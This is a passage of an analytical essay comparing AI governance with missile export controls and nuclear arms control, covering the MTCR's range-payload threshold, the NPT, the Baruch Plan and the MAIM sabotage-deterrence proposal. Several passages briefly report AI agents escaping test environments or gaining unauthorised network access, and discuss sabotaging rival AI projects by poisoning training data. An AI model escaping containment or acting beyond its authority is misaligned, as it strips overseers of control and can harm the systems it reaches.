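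The incident channel may be the most useful of these measures, because it doesn't require either side to slow down or trust the other very much. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might take it for an attack. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation if they believed it. But the call would reveal to a rival what American systems could do and where their safeguards had failed. A government might also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

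Experts interviewed by VOA disagreed somewhat about what the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks that used AI and accidents during research, and said that anything involving the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a lower threshold, with governments reporting any AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, since officials in Washington can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent that its developer hasn't reported.

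## Comparison with long-range missiles

Rockets are a simpler case of dual use than AI, because the civilian and military versions are nearly the same machine, and many space launchers started out as missiles. A space rocket and a ballistic missile both burn their fuel in the first few minutes, and then the payload coasts into orbit or down to a target. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of 35 states that coordinate their limits on missile exports. According to the US government's handbook for the regime, MTCR (2017), the critical differences between the two kinds of rocket are the payload and the intended use, though engineers who turn a satellite launcher into a missile also have to change its guidance program.

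A buyer can change a rocket's payload and use after the sale, so a government that sells rocket technology has to judge the buyer as well as the rocket.

### India's rockets

According to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the American research institute CSIS, the United States helped India, Brazil and Pakistan with research rockets in the 1950s and 1960s. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and put a satellite into orbit with its own launcher in 1980. In 1989 it tested the Agni, a ballistic missile whose first stage came from that launcher. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who had directed the launcher project, also led the missile programme.

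In the 1960s, American officials who looked only at the equipment would have seen instruments for studying the upper atmosphere. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) notes that they later became much stricter and imposed sanctions over a larger Indian satellite launcher. Yet India joined the regime in 2016, when it had nuclear weapons and missiles that could fly thousands of kilometres. Its rockets had become more dangerous since the 1980s, but its relations with the United States had improved. Italy had blocked its entry for a time because India had arrested two Italian servicemen.

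### The regime and its threshold

Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987. It is a voluntary arrangement with no secretariat, inspectors or penalties. Each government decides on export licences under its own law, but members share information, make joint decisions by consensus and agree not to approve a sale that another member has refused. Few states have joined since the early 2000s, and the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2022) found that only three non-members had used the official procedure for adopting the rules without joining.

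The regime divides its control list into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with major subsystems such as rocket stages and re-entry vehicles. Under MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports "regardless of their purpose", so it also covers satellite launchers. A member may make a rare exception if the buyer's government makes binding promises about the item's use. Members do not export factories for Category I items at all.

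Category II consists mostly of dual-use goods, such as propellants, navigation instruments and test equipment. It also includes complete rockets that fly 300 km or more with a smaller payload. Members decide on Category II exports case by case, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes, aims and promises, and the risk that terrorists will obtain the goods. An exporter also needs permission to sell an unlisted item if the authorities warn that the buyer may want it for a missile that could deliver weapons of mass destruction.

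The two numbers came from a Pentagon working group in June 1983, according to a history by Richard Speier that CSIS quotes. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The officials took the range from a map of Korea. They reckoned that 300 km was about the shortest range useful to a planner who wanted to keep missiles well behind the front and still hit targets far beyond it. Alberque and Wright instead trace the range to the Soviet Scud missile. The accounts are compatible, since the Scud was the only widely sold ballistic missile above the threshold in 1987.

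### A worked example

Officials cannot rely on a manufacturer's brochure to apply the threshold, because a rocket that carries less flies further. They have to estimate what it could do with full tanks on its best trajectory. The following calculation uses an invented rocket. Its speed when the fuel runs out is roughly

*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁) − *k*

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass at launch, *m*₁ is its mass without fuel and *k* is the speed it loses to gravity and air resistance. For short flights the best range is about *v*² / *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose that the empty rocket weighs 1,000 kg and holds 3,700 kg of propellant, with *u* at 2,300 metres per second and *k* at 800.

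| Payload | Speed when the fuel runs out | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kg | 2.30 km per second | 540 km |
| 500 kg | 2.06 km per second | 430 km |
| 700 kg | 1.86 km per second | 350 km |
| 900 kg | 1.69 km per second | 290 km |

A seller could advertise this rocket as carrying 300 kg for 540 km, which is below the payload limit, or 900 kg for 290 km, which is below the range limit. Both descriptions would be true, but the rocket belongs in Category I because it can carry 500 kg for 430 km.

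The same reasoning applies to most satellite launchers. A satellite in low orbit travels at nearly 8 km per second, several times the speed needed to fly 300 km. According to the handbook, a launcher for satellites lighter than 500 kg might therefore be able to send more than 500 kg beyond the 300 km limit.

### What the regime achieved

The regime helped slow or stop several missile programmes. Alberque and Wright list the Condor II, a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, as well as Libya's larger missiles and the programmes of India and South Korea. CSIS adds that South Africa and Brazil gave up programmes. These governments also faced diplomatic pressure and received economic incentives, so nobody can say how much export controls achieved by themselves. According to CNAS's *Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017), the controls did more against long-range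 ballistic missiles than against cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere like aircraft. Three states had cruise missiles in 1987, and Alberque and Wright counted 23 states and one armed group with them by 2021.

The Missile Technology Control Regime failed most clearly with North Korea and Iran. Both built large missile forces despite its restrictions, and both have since supplied missiles to Russia, a member of the regime. Iran also supplied ballistic missiles to Yemen. Alberque and Wright conclude that a state that wants advanced missiles and will pay for them is likely to get them, though the regime can delay it and raise the cost.

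The members did not always agree on what the rules required. France sold cruise missiles to the United Arab Emirates over strong American objections, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The political side of missiles*. China promised to follow the guidelines without joining, and twice won relief from American sanctions by making such promises. It repeatedly broke them, according to Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*. Ford was previously the American official responsible for non-proliferation, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

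Delay can still be very valuable, since ten years may be enough to outlast a dictator or give neighbours time to build defences. But it is a more modest aim than permanently keeping a weapon from a hostile state.

### Drones and the recent American changes

The regime's founders put drones on the list because the drones of the 1980s were mostly practice targets or short-range scouts and resembled missiles. A modern surveillance drone takes off, watches an area for a day and returns, more like a piloted aircraft. Many still meet the Category I definition, so the presumption of denial applied to them, and other countries supplied drones instead. CSIS blames the regime for Ukraine flying Turkish rather than American drones when Russia invaded in 2022. It adds that China sells drones without the conditions on use that the United States imposes.

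American governments have responded by changing how they read the rules, because they could not get the consensus needed to rewrite them:

- In July 2020 the first Trump administration moved many drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour from Category I to Category II.
- In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed more Category I exports to selected partners, including some outside the regime, and to more space-launch programmes.
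- In September 2025 the second Trump administration said it would review drone exports in much the same way as exports of piloted fighter aircraft, as Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this could open the way to selling Saudi Arabia more than 100 large drones.
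- In August 2026 a new American defence-industrial strategy left room to relax missile controls further for close allies, according to the Russian magazine Profile.

Each change gives more weight to who the buyer is and less to what the item can do. CSIS wants to go further and replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, while keeping strict controls on rivals.

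The change has a drawback, as Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*. Western governments used to apply the same basic rules to space launchers and ballistic missiles because the two are interchangeable. According to the article, he considers this the "bedrock" of their opposition to satellite launchers in Iran and North Korea. If Washington now helps friendly countries outside the regime build launchers, it will find it harder to convince neutral governments that the launchers are the problem, and will have to say openly that it trusts some countries and not others.

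### What range and payload would be for AI

Range and payload make a good threshold because they describe what a rocket can do, and an engineer can calculate both before launch. For AI, regulators have mostly tried to set a threshold by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

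Training compute is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve close testing. Developers know it before training begins, it is hard to get wrong by accident, and the most capable models usually need a lot of it. But it is a much worse measure of danger than a missile's range and payload.

Training compute measures the effort that went into a model, whereas range and payload measure what a missile can do. The physics of getting 500 kg to a target 300 km away has not changed since 1987, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, well under the European limit. Lowering the limit to catch it would also catch many harmless models.

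Two models trained with the same compute can also have very different abilities, depending on what they were trained on. A model trained mainly to translate novels would be much less useful to a hacker than one trained to find flaws in software. Developers can give a model some of a stronger model's abilities by training it on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation, and it takes far less compute than training the stronger model did.

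AI has a trade-off similar to the one between a missile's range and payload. A weaker model may do the work of a stronger one if its user lets it run for longer, makes many attempts or gives it better tools. Missile experts account for their trade-off by calculating the best the rocket could do. An AI tester can only try many setups and report the best result, and somebody may find a better setup a month later, after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

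Testing what a model can do would provide a closer equivalent. A model's "range" might be the length of a job it can finish without help, and its "payload" the harm a user could do with the results. A government could set the threshold at breaking into a defined type of well-protected network in half of its attempts, at a cost below some fixed sum. Such a test would have to change as defences improved, and it would also cover models that security engineers need, but it would measure something close to the danger that worries governments.

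The missile threshold has also become outdated, over several decades. Officials in 1983 assumed that a missile accurate only to within several kilometres was mainly useful for carrying a nuclear weapon. Cheap precise guidance has since made lighter conventional missiles much more valuable, so the 500 kg threshold is now a less reliable guide to a buyer's intentions. In 1992 the regime's members also extended their controls to systems that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. A threshold for AI could become outdated much sooner than the missile threshold did.

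### Tests, parts and suppliers

Long-range missile tests are hard to hide. The rocket is hot and bright, flies for many minutes and comes down where ships and aircraft may be travelling. More than 140 states have signed the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement to announce launches in advance. China has not signed it. In July 2026 it gave Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea only a few hours' notice before firing a submarine-launched missile into the South Pacific, and the following month more than 40 countries called for at least 24 hours' notice, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*. The countries involved all knew the test had happened and disagreed only about how much warning China should have given.

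A developer can train and test a dangerous AI model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Satellites can photograph the building and its power supply but not what the computers are doing. A government may therefore learn about a rival's new model only when the rival announces it or uses it.

A missile also needs parts that are hard to make and have few other uses. A re-entry vehicle has to protect a warhead from intense heat as it falls through the atmosphere, and hardly any civilian firm needs one. The handbook's example of a less specialised part is a titanium-coated pump, which may have been designed for a missile but can also move other corrosive fluids. Nearly everything in an AI system likewise has other uses. Advanced chips come closest to being specialised parts, which is why governments control their export, but the same chip can train a medical model or a hacking model.

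The regime began as a cartel of seven suppliers with a strong technical lead. It became less effective as more countries learned to make rockets. The 2017 handbook lists 20 countries that produced complete rockets, including North Korea, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. The supply of AI is more concentrated in some ways, since only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But several of those companies are Chinese, so a cartel of American allies would leave out China, one of the two main suppliers. A single company can also supply the whole world by publishing an open-weight model, which anyone may download.

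The rules on missiles would not stop that company, because the regime exempts technology "in the public domain", which it defines as anything made available without limits on further distribution. The exemption does little harm for a textbook on rocket engines, because a reader still has to build the engine, but someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product.

AI also weakens controls on missiles themselves. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers technical assistance, including training and consulting, because a buyer with the right parts may not know how to assemble them. An AI model can give some of that help to anyone with an internet connection, and a group in Yemen has already used one in missile work.

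### Copies and civilian demand

Export controls on missiles work partly because missiles get used up. A state without a factory has to buy replacements for the missiles it fires, and the supplier can refuse to sell them. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime are strictest about exporting factories, because a state with its own factory no longer needs to buy missiles and can start selling them.

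By this logic, the weights of a powerful model should be in the same class as a factory, because anyone who has them can copy the model. The comparison is imperfect, because the weights alone aren't enough to train a better model. But the guidelines rely on the buyer's promise not to copy an item or pass it on, and a supplier is much more likely to notice a broken promise about a rocket stage than about a file.

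Civilian demand for rockets is also small compared with demand for a general-purpose technology like AI. The world carries out a few hundred orbital launches a year, and a developing country that cannot buy a rocket can usually pay someone else to launch its satellite.

The pressure to relax missile controls was strong even with so few customers. In 1979 South Korea accepted an American limit of 180 km on the range of its missiles. The two governments raised the limit to 300 km in 1997 and 800 km in 2012, and dropped it in 2021 as the North Korean threat grew. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* argues that American restrictions sometimes had perverse effects on close allies. South Korea's first successful satellite launcher, for instance, had a Russian first stage. Controls on AI would face pressure from many more customers, and from suppliers with far more money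 to lose.

### How far the comparison supports the who-controls argument

Missiles are good evidence that the holder matters. Britain's submarines carry American Trident missiles that could destroy American cities. The United States helps maintain those missiles, but it treats North Korean missiles as a grave threat. British and North Korean crews can control their missiles equally well, so the difference in threat comes from what each government might order.

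But the regime's presumption of denial applied to allies as well, because missiles and designs can spread further than the seller intended. In 1978 Taiwan tested a missile allegedly derived from American technology and from designs supplied by Israel. Friendly governments can also fall. The United States sold advanced F-14 fighters to the shah of Iran, and the Islamic Republic inherited them in 1979. These cases suggest that a government worried about who will hold AI should also limit what it gives its allies, especially what it can't take back.

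The missile record offers much less reason to expect a lasting lead over China. Ford argues that the post-cold-war controls were designed for small "rogue" states at the edge of the international system and are poorly suited to competition between great powers. CSIS says the regime was aimed earlier at the Soviet Union's client states, but most of those were weak buyers too. A country that has to import its engines and guidance systems is easier to delay than one with its own AI laboratories, engineers and chip industry. Export controls may therefore keep powerful AI from a poor dictatorship for some years but do little to keep it from China.

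Missiles also cannot affect whether people keep control of AI. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and the Indian government later dismissed three air force officers. The accident could have started a war, but it was over once the missile landed. An AI agent that goes wrong may keep working and choose new targets. The regime's guidelines depend on the buyer's government being able to ensure that an item is used only for its stated purpose, which no government could do with an AI system it no longer controlled.

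## Comparison with nuclear weapons

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei criticised the Trump administration for moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

The remark compares a chip to a finished weapon, but a chip is an ingredient, closer to enriched uranium. It also compares China to North Korea, which is poor and has to import or steal much of its technology, whereas China designs chips and trains models that are months behind the best American ones. The sale would matter as much as Amodei thinks only if China couldn't soon make equally good chips itself. He believes it can't, and said the United States was "many years ahead of China" in chipmaking, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

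Amodei also assumed that the danger comes from the buyer, since nobody would say the same about selling these chips to Japan. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and gains if they are short of chips. But Semafor reports that Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, so he was criticising one of his own backers.

Other people in the industry make similar comparisons. A 2026 article in the journal Foreign Affairs, translated into Russian in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, discusses the problems with these comparisons. It reports that Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

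### How scholars use the comparison

The 43 works in Hatz's review fall into four groups, according to the problem they address.

| Problem | Nuclear history that scholars study | One lesson they draw |
|---|---|---|
| How a powerful new technology starts | The discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts to control it | Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, so AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead |
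| International security | Deterrence, the arms race and the space race | Governments compete for prestige as well as safety |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms control treaties | Inspectors need something physical to check, such as chips |
| Safety rules at home | The regulation of nuclear power stations | A developer should have to show that a risk is below a set limit |

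Hatz argues that scholars use the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in three ways that don't require the two to be closely alike. This responds to critics, who often say the two differ too much for such lessons to carry over. First, scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, which help them specify how the two cases differ. Second, they look for warnings, so a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is as useful to them as one that would work. Third, they use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered giving up a powerful technology before.

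This is a good defence of the scholars, but a weaker one of a speaker who compares a chip sale with arming North Korea, because that comparison persuades people only if they think the two cases are alike. Nuclear history can also lead people to imagine different policies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that a congressional advisory body used the same history in 2024 to recommend a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Hatz also reports a warning from some of the scholars that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can know how it would have gone under other policies.

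### Where critics see the differences

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn rejected the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that splitting the atom matters politically mainly because of the bomb, whereas most uses of AI will be commercial. They also argue that AI has no ingredient that a few states can withhold as they withhold plutonium. Their most interesting argument is that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how its neighbours treat it. AI, they argue, adds to a state's power by degrees, and an old, crude model is little use against a good one.

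If Horowitz and Kahn are right about that, "keeping AI from a hostile state" has no clear meaning. Governments can only argue about how good a rival's AI will be, and when. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. They go too far in saying that AI is "not a weapon at all". Unlike electricity or the combustion engine, an AI agent that breaks into a computer network carries out the attack itself.

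*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts most weight on the distinction between civil and military uses. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. The article makes the distinction sound sharper than it is, since some countries separate plutonium for use in reactors. But inspectors can at least measure enrichment, and they have no similar test for an AI model that could design both medicines and nerve agents.

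Governments built nuclear weapons, but Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. A government that wants to keep AI from an adversary must therefore first control companies that want to sell it.

Gibbons finds one similarity that supporters of the comparison seldom mention. The American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. In both cases, she sees a danger in so much depending on one person. Missiles, however, would kill within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, through the people who use it. She quotes the Foreign Affairs article's claim that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to a public release.

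*Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could lead policymakers back to the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous episodes of the arms race. The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is a fair example of such thinking.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and its officials considered giving it up. That March the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, commissioned by the State Department, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Any national uranium plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

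Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. His plan added penalties that no great power could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls began.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, Soviet leaders would have had to open their country to inspectors while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Hatz lists other causes of the failure, including growing hostility between the two countries, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have refused any plan.

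Amodei proposed in 2024 that democracies build a clear lead in AI and then offer to share the benefits. The problem is that Chinese leaders would have to accept American superiority first and rely on a promise about what came next, much as Soviet leaders would have had to in 1946.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments had more success with a less ambitious bargain. They signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Its main terms are these:

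- Five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. They were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.
- All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and agreed to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material.
- In return, members could obtain peaceful nuclear technology.

President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. There are nine today. According to the magazine Asterisk, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected eight more states to have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

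Several of those countries were friends or allies of the United States, yet it worked with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, on a treaty to stop all of them except China from getting the bomb. The treaty recognised communist China as a nuclear power because of the date of its first test, but was meant to keep West Germany and Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons. American officials also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Nuclear history therefore only partly supports the view that the danger depends on who has the weapon. American officials considered a bomb in hostile hands worse than one in friendly hands, but they also saw almost every new nuclear state as a danger. A friendly government might fall or start a local war, and each new arsenal gave neighbouring countries a reason to build their own.

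The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. The Foreign Affairs article argues that pressure from the superpowers, the cost of a bomb and changes in domestic politics often did more. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes largely because of the expense. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand the pressure and got the bomb. North Korea had joined the treaty in 1985 and withdrew in 2003.

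### Why a similar bargain on AI would be harder

Most countries could give up the bomb and still have nuclear electricity, which made the Non-Proliferation Treaty a reasonable exchange. But the AI model that a government might want to withhold is often the same one that a partner country wants for its hospitals and factories, so the partner would have to give up these civilian uses as well as a weapon.

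The superpowers also had a shared interest in 1968. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which found that the NPT became possible only when each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like. The dialogue Washington and Beijing began in 2026 might produce that shared idea, but so far their officials have agreed on little beyond the need for human control.

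Public fear also helped. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Foreign Affairs article says that AI has had no comparable event. Models from several companies have escaped their test environments, but these escapes are remote from most people's lives and haven't caused large-scale harm. The article says they are unlikely to create enough political pressure for lasting oversight.

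Scholars have nevertheless designed several versions of an NPT for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would limit the number of states with advanced AI, set rules for how they use it and share the benefits. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate their own developers, share benefits and deny essential supplies to non-members. Haydn Belfield proposes allowing only countries with good enough AI laws to have powerful chips.

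Belfield's test has an advantage over a list of friends and enemies, because a government could pass it by changing its behaviour. But someone would have to decide which governments pass, and China and the United States are unlikely to accept each other's judgement. All three schemes would also divide the world into countries with the best AI and countries without it. Many states without nuclear weapons have long complained of a similar division under the NPT, though they gave up much less than countries without the best AI would.

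Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments focus more on limiting what states do with AI than on limiting who has it. They cite a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for encounters at sea without giving up any ships, and a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to use hacking to steal intellectual property. Such promises are easier to obtain than disarmament, though American officials later accused China of breaking the 2015 pledge. They also recommend copying the Outer Space Treaty, which makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their AI companies closely.

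Not everyone wants an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) find traditional arms control poorly suited to AGI and suggest a cartel that would separate military from civilian uses. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governments should learn to govern AI at home before attempting an international system. That order seems right, because a US president can't reliably promise Beijing that American companies will hold back if no American law requires it.

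### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals who can't agree on limits may still deter each other. Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power keeps enough weapons safe from a first strike to destroy the attacker afterwards, so neither side attacks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted this idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their reasoning goes as follows:

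1. One state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, probably by handing AI research over to AI systems that improve their own successors.
2. Its rivals lose either way. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them all.
3. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, and they have the means. They can spy on it, bribe insiders, corrupt its training data, attack its cooling or power supply through the internet, and as a last resort bomb it.
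4. The state can't protect the project. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage them during construction.
5. Since every government knows all this, none of them makes the attempt, and superintelligence arrives later.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that this already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They use this to argue against the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project, which would probably occupy a desert compound visible by satellite. They don't expect China to wait while Americans there try to gain power over China.

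MAIM differs from its nuclear model in one important way. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it has happened, but a state that practises MAIM has to stop a project before it has harmed anyone. This affects how reliable the threat must be. Suppose that success would gain a state *G*, that failure would cost it *L*, and that *q* is its chance of finishing before a rival interferes. The attempt is worthwhile if

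*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

In a nuclear attack, the attacker risks losing its own cities, so its loss from failure, *L*, might be 100 times its gain from success, *G*. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the attacker is more than 99% sure of escaping retaliation, so even a doubtful threat deters it. Under MAIM, a state whose attempt to build superintelligence fails loses some chips and time, while success might bring lasting dominance. If *G* is 10 times *L*, the attempt is worthwhile once it has about a 9% chance of success, so rivals would need to be able to stop about 91% of such attempts to deter it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sabotage is a weaker deterrent than retaliation. Rivals must be able to sabotage attempts more reliably as the expected gain from superintelligence grows.

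States can strengthen the deterrent by making the consequences of failure worse. The highest step in *Superintelligence Strategy*'s scale of responses includes threats against targets unrelated to AI, but such threats also bring the two sides much closer to an ordinary war.

### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A dangerous AI project is much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, because a government might easily mistake it for work on a better chatbot. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes an optimistic view of spying, saying that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Satellites can also find undeclared data centres, but an important advance might need no new building. Neither method would reliably show how close a project was to success.

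Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In a proposal they call speculative, AI inspectors might examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting software, and neither could safely let the other write it.

Choosing a threshold for action is a harder problem. The paper treats fully autonomous AI research as the dangerous stage, but companies such as Anthropic seem to be approaching it gradually, so a Chinese official who believed in MAIM would have no obvious point at which to act. The paper advises governments to make clear in advance what would provoke them, but it also lists the choice of thresholds among its "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no technical fix.

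As far as the public record shows, China has responded to recent American models with complaints and with Xi's request for safeguards. This doesn't look much like a working system of mutual sabotage. Sabotage may still have happened in secret. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that this makes sabotage easier to hide. But a developer who blames the failure on a software bug won't learn that continuing is dangerous, so hidden sabotage can delay a project without deterring the next one.

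If the victim does recognise an attack, it may think a larger one is beginning. The paper proposes that rivals agree on the order of possible responses, develop more ways to disable projects through cyberattacks, and build data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos. These measures would reduce the number of deaths, but a frightened government could still treat an attack on its power supply as an act of war.

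The best precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria without starting a larger war, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and about eight months later they began a much bigger air war against Iran. China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran could not do. In the early 1960s, before China's first nuclear test, American officials seriously considered crippling its nuclear programme but decided against it.

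In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies standing in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, because both would burn, but each can behave in ways that make an accidental fire more likely. MAIM would depend on threats of this kind if sabotage ever went beyond computer networks.

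### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

A race is worth its risks only if the winner gains a decisive advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it could not dictate terms to Stalin, who tightened his hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, while the Soviet army was large and close to western Europe. American leaders were also reluctant to use the bomb again, although *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union.

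The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and might have lasted longer without the spies in the Manhattan Project. Four years is several times longer than most estimates of the present American lead in AI. No other country had nuclear weapons during that time, whereas China already has AI that is nearly as good as America's.

The United States had no nuclear-armed rival in 1945, but China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads. Even a much bigger American lead in AI could not be decisive while enough of those warheads would survive an attack for China to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore distinguishes between "subnuclear dominance" and a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could defeat others in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a strategic monopoly would not. AI might make a strategic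 monopoly possible by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defence work.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises the same possibility and notes that military planners have long considered a first strike that would cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. Such a strike would have to work almost perfectly. If a country had 300 warheads, destroying 95% of them would leave 15, and destroying 99% would leave three, enough to destroy three cities. The attacker could not rehearse against the real enemy, which might hide its weapons, move them or launch them early once it learned of the danger. An AI lead could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war long before it enabled a country to win one.

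The argument for a decisive advantage is stronger if superintelligence speeds up every kind of military research at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison overstates the role of technology, because smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spaniards. No one knows how quickly a superintelligence could turn ideas into working weapons, which would still need factories and tests.

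### AI-aided bombing in Iran

The air war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested what an advantage in AI could do for a strong military. American planners found targets with the Maven Smart System, which combines video, radar, intercepted signals and older records. In the Second World War and Vietnam, up to six months could pass between collecting intelligence and a bombing mission, according to Craig Jones, a Newcastle University academic cited in Fortune (2026). AI has greatly shortened that time. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* credits new technology with giving American forces "a decisive advantage" and says they essentially neutralised Iran's air defences in the first 100 hours.

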